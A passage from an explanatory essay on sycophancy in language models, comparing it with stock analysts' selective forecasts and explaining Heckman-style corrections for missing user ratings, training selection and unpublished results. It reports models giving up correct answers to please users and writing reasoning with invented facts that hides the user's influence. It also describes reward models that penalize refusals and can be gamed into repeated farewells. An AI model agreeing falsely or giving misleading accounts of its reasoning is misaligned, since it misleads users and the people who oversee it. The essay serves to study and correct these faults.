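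Even so, Ni and Zou call what they found a represented premise and "not a belief". The models that gave in also represented the step behind the majority's answer, which in this example is Italy. A model may well represent Spain because the question mentions the Sagrada Familia, and Italy because somebody mentioned Rome. Strengthening the original step inside the two Qwen models brought back the original answer. This did not work in Gemma, although the step was about as easy to read there as in the larger Qwen, so information can be readable in a model without controlling what the model states.

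Failing to find a suppressed answer is also only weak evidence that it isn't there. In an earlier check, Ni and Zou had a coordinator tell the model which answer letter to report, whatever its own view. They knew the model's own letter, but their reading method didn't rank it first in any of 1,000 cases. Other studies that look for a suppressed answer letter and don't find one could have the same problem.

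### Different kinds of agreement inside the model

Different internal processes can produce identical replies. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with a user's correct claim, agreement with a false one, and exaggerated praise. They used only questions the model could answer correctly without a hint.

In Qwen3-30B's early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly separate from both throughout. Strengthening or weakening any one of the three directions changed the corresponding behaviour with little effect on the others, so reducing flattery may not reduce agreement with false claims.

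However, the separation doesn't show why the model agrees. Agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5 differs from agreeing that 18 − 12 = 6 in that the first statement is false, so the direction for sycophantic agreement may partly reflect that the statement is false rather than a tendency to please.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also looked for the mechanism, by removing individual weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely a sycophantic reply would become without it:

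estimated increase in loss = −*w* × ∂loss/∂*w*,

where a higher loss means a less likely reply. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero, leaving out those that mattered most for ordinary answers. Both models became less sycophantic, and their general abilities hardly changed. But they also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, although the researchers had used no such examples to choose the weights.

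When they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same as before. Two selections based on different samples of sycophantic replies shared 70% to 85% of their weights. Deferring to a user therefore seems to depend partly on the weights used to accept information from anyone, and partly on other weights. Removing the weights selected for sycophancy had no consistent effect on excessive praise or emotional validation, which fits Vennemeyer's result.

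In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tried to distinguish three types of agreement, which come from warmth, seeking approval and avoiding conflict. A classifier using only the replies identified the type correctly 57.8% of the time, while one using a Gemma 2 model's internal activity was always correct from layer 14 onward.

Most of these replies came from prompts that told the model to play a particular character, each with its own instructions, so the classifier could succeed by detecting which instructions the model had received. It was still 96.7% accurate when the researchers dropped the characters and varied only the social situation, but the situations also differed in content. Removing the corresponding directions from the model changed its behaviour by less than 7%, so the behaviour depended little on what the classifier detected, even when the classifier was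 perfectly accurate.

### Reasoning that leaves out the user

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text isn't necessarily the model's private opinion. In the experiments in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, writing out the reasoning usually reduced sycophancy, as the table of users and professors shows. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave up correct answers in response to a user's suggestion about twice as often when it reasoned first.

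When a model did side with the user, its reasoning often did not show why. The reasoning was similar in length, sentence structure and emotional tone to reasoning written without a suggestion. On factual questions, some of it included invented facts or calculation errors that led to the suggested answer. On questions of judgement, it tended to give arguments for only one side.

The researchers describe some of these justifications as deceptive. But a model that is already likely to answer B may produce a faulty calculation because text that concludes B is likely to contain one. Although the calculation misleads the reader in either case, it can't show on its own that the model had worked out the correct answer and concealed it.

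They also measured how far three open models leaned towards the user's answer at ten points in their reasoning. The lean changed as the models wrote, so the user's suggestion hadn't determined the answer from the start. When a model moved away from the suggestion, it rarely wrote that the user was wrong. A reader could therefore miss the user's influence whether or not the model followed the suggestion.

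A model's internal activity can provide a little more information about sycophancy than its text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared classifiers based on a reasoning model's internal activity with classifiers based on its text. For two Qwen models, both kinds were about equally good at detecting weakly sycophantic steps. On the most strongly sycophantic steps, the internal classifiers were more accurate by 5.1 percentage points for the larger model and 3.1 for the smaller one. This advantage is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't suggest that a fully formed opinion is hidden behind the text.

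### Inconsistency without a motive

Malmendier and Shanthikumar could treat a mismatch as a sign of strategy because they expected a sincere analyst to be consistent. But language models often contradict themselves when nobody has anything to gain. In Ni and Zou's experiment, replacing Qwen3.5-4B's first answer with the words "(answer submitted)" raised the share of questions on which it gave in from 8% to 89%, even though the question, the other participants and the audience stayed the same. If the researchers had also changed the audience, they could easily have wrongly attributed the increase to that change.

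An audience test therefore needs several wordings for each audience, and the difference between audiences has to be larger than the differences between wordings. *SyPS* (2026) proposes a measure of how much sycophancy scores depend on prompt wording, which could be used for that comparison. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad similarly swapped the code words for the user and the private grader, so that a reaction to a code word couldn't be mistaken for a reaction to the audience.

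If a model consistently shifted its answers towards the views of whoever was watching, that would be better evidence, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned to do this from rewards. People are often more agreeable in public than in private, and a model trained on their writing could reproduce this in a named ballot. Researchers could separate these two explanations by repeating the ballot and the private-grader test at successive stages of training. An audience effect that appeared only when developers began rewarding approval would be much closer to the behaviour of an analyst who publishes a buy rating and privately advises clients to sell.

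## Third test: can missing cases be corrected for?

An analyst who thinks badly of a company can stop covering it. Comparing what the analyst tells different audiences would then reveal nothing, because the recommendations and forecasts the analyst does publish will agree.

Suppose five analysts expect a company to earn $0.80, $0.90, $1.00, $1.10 and $1.20 a share. Their average is $1.00, which turns out to be right. If the two analysts with the lowest forecasts don't publish them, the published average is $1.10, which is 10 cents too high even though none of the analysts altered their forecasts.

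### Analysts who drop a company

McNichols and O'Brien tested whether analysts choose companies this way in *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (1997). Their data covered 3,774 companies and 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). Analysts were more likely to give a "strong buy" rating to companies they had just started covering than to others they followed. They gave lower ratings to companies they were about to drop than to those they kept.

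Flattery could also explain these ratings, so the companies' later performance matters. Return on equity (profit relative to the shareholders' stake) was highest for companies the analysts had newly added, followed by those they continued to cover, those they dropped, and those none of them covered. The analysts' enthusiasm for new companies was therefore at least partly justified.

Scherbina (2002), in *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News*, cites another of their findings, that forecasts for newly added companies were less inflated than the last forecasts for companies that analysts dropped. If analysts had started covering companies to flatter them, forecasts should have been most inflated at the start.

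Staying silent can still be in an analyst's interest. Any investor can act on a recommendation to buy, but usually only those who already own the shares can act on a recommendation to sell, so good news brings a brokerage more trades. An analyst who publishes bad news can also lose access to the company's managers. McNichols and O'Brien found a median of 98 days between upgrades and 127 days between downgrades, which suggests that analysts delay even the bad news they do publish. An analyst may therefore believe every forecast they make but choose which ones to publish out of self-interest.

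### What silence reveals

Missing forecasts distort the published average more when analysts disagree more. If the five estimates were $0.60, $0.80, $1.00, $1.20 and $1.40, the same two analysts' silence would raise the average by 20 cents instead of 10.

Scherbina looked for this pattern in American companies between 1983 and 2000, sorting them into five groups by how much analysts' published forecasts differed. Forecasts were most over-optimistic in the group with the most disagreement, and they also fell fastest there during the year. But analysts who deliberately start high and come down later could produce much the same decline. Even the lowest published forecasts fell during the year, which withholding forecasts could explain on its own only if analysts withheld above-average forecasts as well as below-average ones. Scherbina therefore allows that deliberate optimism and withheld forecasts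 may both contribute.

A later study, *Suppressed Negative Information and Future Underperformance* (Scherbina, 2008), measures silence more directly, by the proportion of analysts who stop revising their annual forecasts. A higher proportion predicted disappointing earnings and a fall in the stock price when the company announced them. Ashour and Hao also report that analysts with negative views tend to stop issuing forecasts rather than issue low ones, according to Walton College's *Beat the Street*.

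The missing news is sometimes good. WashU's *Stock analysts accentuate the negative so firms can achieve more positives* (2019) describes a study by Berger, Ham and Kaplan of 8,860 analysts over 71 quarters. Analysts lowered their forecasts of current earnings more often than they raised them (19.5% against 13%), but they raised share-price targets and forecasts of later earnings more often than they lowered them (11.2% against 9.3%). They seem to leave some good news out of the current forecast, which makes it easier for the company to beat. A researcher who assumed that the missing forecasts were always the low ones would correct these figures in the wrong direction.

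### Reconstructing the consensus

If analysts' estimates follow a bell curve, a researcher can calculate how much silence raises the published average. Let μ be the mean of all the estimates and σ their standard deviation, and suppose everyone more than *c* standard deviations below the mean stays silent. The published average is then

μ + σ × φ(*c*) / Φ(*c*),

where φ(*c*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *c* and Φ(*c*) is the share of analysts who publish. The first set of five estimates has a standard deviation of about 14 cents, and 40% of the analysts are silent, which makes *c* about 0.25 and the ratio about 0.64. The formula gives a bias of 9 cents, close to the actual 10, although five evenly spaced numbers are hardly a bell curve.

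Hayes and Levine (2000), in *An Approach to Adjusting Analysts' Consensus Forecasts for Selection Bias*, estimated which bell curve, with its lower end cut off, was most likely to have produced the published forecasts. The mean of the complete curve predicted earnings more accurately and with less bias than the mean or median of the published forecasts. If investors were already making the same correction, this mean should also have been more closely related to market returns, but it was not.

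This method infers the silent analysts from the shape of the published forecasts, so it needs no other information about them. That makes it easy to use but fragile, because it may add pessimists who never existed if the true estimates are lopsided.

### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman published a more general correction in 1979. It uses one equation for whether a researcher observes a case and another for the outcome:

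the researcher observes the case if *a* + *u* > 0

outcome = *b* + *e*.

Here *a* and *b* are the parts that the researcher can predict from recorded characteristics, such as a company's size. The terms *u* and *e* contain everything else, including what the analyst knows and the researcher doesn't. Heckman assumed that *u* and *e* follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, in which *u* has a standard deviation of 1 and *e* has a standard deviation of σ. The average outcome among the observed cases is then

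*b* + ρ × σ × λ(*a*), where λ(*a*) = φ(*a*) / Φ(*a*).

The last factor, λ, is the *inverse Mills ratio*, the same ratio as in the bell-curve calculation. It grows as observed cases become rarer. It is about 0.20 when the researcher observes 90% of similar cases, 0.80 at 50%, and 1.75 at 10%.

Suppose ρ is 0.6 and σ is 10 cents, and analysts publish forecasts for half of the companies of a given kind. The published forecasts will be too high by an average of 0.6 × 10 × 0.80, or about 4.8 cents. If analysts published only 10% of the forecasts, the bias would be about 10.5 cents. If ρ were zero, there would be no bias however many forecasts were missing, because the analysts' reasons for not publishing would be unrelated to their forecasts.

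In the two-step version, the researcher first uses all the cases, including the unobserved ones, to estimate how likely each was to be observed. This gives a value of λ for every observed case. The researcher then adds λ to the outcome equation as an extra variable, and its coefficient estimates ρ × σ. The first step requires a list of the missing cases and their characteristics. For analysts, these cases are the companies they could have covered but didn't.

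A simpler remedy is weighting. If analysts cover small companies half as often as large ones, the researcher counts each covered small company twice. Weighting works when covered and uncovered companies of the same size don't otherwise differ. It can't correct for companies that analysts drop for reasons that aren't in the data.

### Why the correction needs an instrument

Suppose company size is the only characteristic in both of Heckman's equations. Analysts cover large companies more often, so λ falls as size increases. If forecasts for small companies are too high, the cause could be their size or the missing forecasts. The data can hardly distinguish the two, because λ falls in a nearly straight line as size increases. Only the slight curve in λ separates them, and the shape of that curve comes from the assumption of normality.

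An *instrument* solves this problem: a variable that affects whether the researcher observes a case but does not directly affect the outcome. Economists call the second condition an *exclusion restriction*. With an instrument, the researcher can compare companies of the same size that had different chances of coverage.

Good instruments are hard to find. Even the mergers that Hong and Kacperczyk studied, which look promising, violate the exclusion restriction if less competition makes the remaining analysts more optimistic, because a merger then changes the forecasts themselves as well as the coverage.

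*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) used a simulation to measure how much an instrument matters. Each run had 2,000 cases with known outcomes, about half of them hidden. The unrecorded causes of selection had a correlation of up to 0.9 with those of the outcome. Each method gave ranges that should have contained 90% of new outcomes. The table covers the regions where the simulation hid most cases, at a correlation of 0.9. For comparison with the errors in the last column, the outcome's random noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

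| Method | Instrument available | Outcomes inside the range | Average error of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Yes | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighting by the exact probabilities | Yes | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, two-step | Yes | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman, two-step | No | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | No | 84.7% | 0.582 |

With an instrument, the two-step correction removed nearly all the bias. Weighting gave worse results than no correction. Where few cases are observed, the ones that do appear tend to have unusual unrecorded causes, and weighting makes them count for more.

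The ranges in the last row contained 84.7% of the outcomes only because they were so wide. Without an instrument, fitting both equations together gave an estimated correlation of 0.14 instead of 0.9, and the predictions were still badly wrong. A researcher who checked only the ranges could wrongly conclude that the correction had worked.

The simulation also favours Heckman's method, because it draws errors from the normal distribution that the method assumes. Howe then used a known rule to hide cases in real data on Californian house prices and wine quality, again with an instrument. In the regions with the most hidden cases, the two-step method gave the best-calibrated ranges of any method using incomplete data, but no method reached 90%.

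### Which users leave feedback

In work on language models, cases can go missing when users decide whether to rate a reply, when developers choose conversations for training, and when researchers decide which results to publish. No one seems to have applied Heckman's correction to sycophancy at any of these points. There is evidence that cases do go missing, but the corrections described here are mostly proposals by analogy.

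Few users rate replies. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), spread over 2% of conversations. The researchers also used a language model to judge the sentiment of the developers' next messages, which gave a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns. This method also misses cases, because a third of the conversations contained only one developer message and so had no next message to judge. Some of those developers may have left because the first answer was all they needed.

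The few ratings that exist come disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave a "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. These reactions were concentrated in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left them when ending a conversation warmly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of Meta's social chatbots, reports a similar pattern for thumbs-up ratings. Users often left a useful clarifying question unrated and rated the final answer instead, or gave a thumbs-up at the end of the conversation, where flattery is common.

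Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict Love reactions, treating every message without one as a negative example. They raised the share of positive examples to 10% of the training data. This helps the model learn from rare reactions, but it can't identify satisfied users who didn't react. The reward model sometimes penalized appropriate refusals, since users rarely respond to a refusal with Love. When the researchers gave this reward more weight in training, Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test. However, optimizing it too hard could produce repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

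Treating silence as dislike can make users appear to prefer agreement. Suppose users are satisfied with 60% of agreeing replies and 60% of correcting ones. They send a heart for 5% of the agreeing replies that satisfy them but only 2% of the correcting ones, perhaps because people feel less like sending a heart after learning they were wrong. Hearts then follow 3% of all agreeing replies and 1.2% of all correcting ones. A reward model trained on these reactions would score agreement much higher, although users liked both kinds of reply equally.

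*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for missing cases. It assumes that a user visibly reacts only when two hidden conditions hold: the user liked the reply and was inclined to react. Its method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability of each condition, uses both to estimate how likely each silent user was to be satisfied, and trains the reward model using those estimates.

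The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that these estimated probabilities are correct. But a reaction rate of 3% could mean that 60% of users were satisfied and 5% of those reacted, or that 30% were satisfied and 10% of those reacted. Both of ImplicitRM's estimates use the same information about the prompt and reply, so the reactions alone don't determine which explanation is correct. This is much like using Heckman's method without an instrument. The researchers tested ImplicitRM on public datasets with known preferences, hiding some labels by a rule they chose. The tests show that it can recover preferences when silence is simulated this way, but real users may be silent for other reasons.

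### Asking users at random

A developer could create an instrument by asking a random sample of users to rate a reply. The request would affect who leaves a rating, but it shouldn't affect which reply a user prefers if it is worded neutrally and shown only after the reply. None of the feedback studies above used this method.

Suppose users can choose between a reply that agrees with them and one that corrects them. In this invented example, 2% of users choose without being asked, and 80% of those prefer agreement. When asked, 20% choose, and 65% of those prefer agreement. With 1,000 users in each group, 16 of the 20 who choose unasked prefer agreement, as do 130 of the 200 who choose when asked. If everyone who chooses unasked would make the same choice when asked, the request brings in 180 more users, of whom 114, or 63%, prefer agreement. The users who choose unasked therefore prefer agreement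 more often than those who choose only when asked.

To estimate what all users prefer, Heckman's formula extends this pattern to those who stayed silent even when asked. The values of λ are 2.42 when 2% respond and 1.40 when 20% do. As a rough calculation that treats the percentages as ordinary averages, let *m* be the share of all users who prefer agreement and *k* the effect of selection:

80 = *m* + 2.42*k*

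65 = *m* + 1.40*k*.

The solution is a *k* of about 14.7 and an *m* of about 44. By this estimate, most users would prefer the correction, although most raters in both groups chose agreement. The random request is good evidence that raters are unusual, but the 44% figure also depends on the bell curve, because 80% of users still gave no rating.

The request could also fail as an instrument if the interruption itself affects which reply users choose, either by annoying them or by making them think harder about which reply was accurate. The developer could check for this by randomly varying the request's wording and timing. Recruiting volunteers would not solve the selection problem. After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned an opt-in test phase for users interested in giving direct feedback. Such users may notice faults that others miss, but they too have chosen whether to give feedback.

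Researchers can also examine a random sample of the unrated conversations. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, recommend a similar method for economists who use a model to label large amounts of text. People label a small sample too, and the researcher uses the differences to correct the model's labels. Suppose a model labels 40% of all unrated conversations as sycophantic. In a random sample, it labels 42% that way while people label 30%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The corrected estimate for all unrated conversations is 40 − 12 = 28%. This would show how often the assistant was sycophantic when users left no rating, but not whether those users liked it.

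Correcting for users who don't rate replies would give developers a better estimate of what users prefer, but users may still prefer agreement. If 63% of all users preferred an agreeing reply, an unbiased reward model would learn that preference. The correction removes only the part of the reward that comes from unrepresentative raters.

### Which conversations enter training

Developers discard many of the replies they could train on. In one step that *CharacterFlywheel* describes, developers add the best-scoring of several replies to a prompt to the training data only if its score reaches a fixed threshold. Otherwise, the prompt contributes nothing to that dataset.

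A strict threshold can enlarge a small bias. Suppose a model writes one reply to each prompt, and half of the replies agree with a mistaken user while the rest correct the user. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5 for agreeing replies and 0 for correcting ones. With a threshold of 0, 69% of the agreeing replies and 50% of the correcting ones pass, so 58% of the training examples show agreement. With a threshold of 2, only 6.7% and 2.3% pass, and the share rises to 75%.

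The choice of prompts matters too. Meta's developers tried to find the hardest prompts by choosing those with the lowest average scores, but found that this selected four times too many romantic and role-playing conversations. Longer conversations tended to get lower scores whether or not they were harder. They switched to prompts whose replies varied widely in score.

Correcting the reward may not undo the effect of the chosen conversations. In another experiment, the developers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model saw, so it couldn't reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which the developers attribute to the model imitating earlier turns. Agreement might spread in the same way through conversations in which an assistant has already given in to the user, but the experiment didn't test that.

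This gap should be easier to correct than missing user ratings, because the developer wrote the selection rule and can keep the discarded replies. Meta's team already compares accepted with rejected replies to look for unwanted habits of style, and could also count how often each group agrees with the user. Weighting alone can't restore replies that had no chance of entering the data, but a developer could admit a random 5% of the replies below the threshold and count each one 20 times, so that they represent all the replies the rule excluded. When human reviewers choose the conversations, the developer could assign them at random and use the reviewer as an instrument. Conversations sent to stricter reviewers would be less likely to enter the data, for reasons unrelated to their content. Howe lists the annotator who collected a case among the possible instruments in machine learning, but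 neither random admission nor the reviewer instrument has been tested on sycophancy here.

A corrected estimate wouldn't change a model that has already learned from the selected data. To find out how much the selection contributed to sycophancy, the developer would have to train one copy on the selected replies and another on a random sample of the same size, then compare how often each gives a sycophantic reply. The random sample would contain worse replies, so the developer should check whether the copies differ in general ability.

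### Which results researchers publish

A research team may test ten prompts and report only the three that produced striking sycophancy, which would make published rates too high. A developer may test a new model on several benchmarks and report only those where it did well, which would make published rates too low. Even the direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear.

Howe tried Heckman's method on a similar problem, using archived machine-learning results published on the website Papers with Code. For each kind of task, Howe listed the eight most commonly reported datasets and noted which results each paper left out. The data contained no instrument, and 8 of the 13 fits failed, giving an estimated correlation of exactly 1 or −1. The other five differed in the direction of the bias they estimated. One fit for image recognition gave a correlation of 0.87, which would mean that papers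 tended to report better results than expected, while a fit for machine translation gave −0.90.

Howe suggests conference page limits and dataset release dates as possible instruments. A paper with less space will report fewer results, and a paper that appeared before a dataset existed can't have left out a bad result on it. Both instruments have weaknesses, because conferences with different page limits may attract different work and newer datasets may be harder. No one has tested either as a correction for published sycophancy rates.

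A blank entry in the archive is also ambiguous, because the researchers may have run the test and left out the result, or never run it. Only the first is a hidden result. A public register in which researchers listed their tests before running them would distinguish the two. An outside body could also choose at random which sycophancy tests each developer must report. The reported results would then be representative of all the tests, so Heckman's assumptions would be unnecessary.

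### Bounds when there is no instrument

Without an instrument, a researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest values that the missing cases allow. Suppose 10% of users choose between an agreeing reply and a correcting one, and 70% of those, or 7% of all users, prefer agreement. The true share of users who prefer agreement would then be 7% if none of the other 90% did, and 97% if all of them did.

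In general, if a share *r* of users leave ratings and a share *q* of those prefer agreement, the true share lies between

*rq* and *rq* + (1 − *r*).

The width of this range is 1 − *r*, the share of users who don't leave ratings. Collecting more data doesn't narrow it if the response rate stays the same. If 10% of users leave ratings, the range is 90 percentage points wide whether there are a thousand ratings or a million. If 70% of raters prefer agreement, more than 71% of users would have to leave ratings before the developer could be sure that most users share that preference.

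The range requires no assumptions about silent users, and modest assumptions can narrow it a lot. If silent users are no more likely than raters to prefer agreement, the share of all users who prefer it is between 7% and 70%. If the share among silent users is within 20 points of the raters' 70%, the share among all users is between 52% and 88%. A developer who relies on such an assumption can state it and test it with random requests. In the example with requests, where 20% of users responded and 65% of them preferred agreement, the range without assumptions is 13% to 93%. Heckman's estimate of 44% is inside that range, and it is more precise only because the method assumes a bell curve.

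Bounds are much more useful for controlled tests, where models answer nearly every question. If a model sided with the user on 20% of the questions it answered and gave no usable answer to 10%, its rate across all questions would be between 18% and 28%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish it from a model that sides with the user half the time, and calculating it requires no instrument or assumption about the missing answers.
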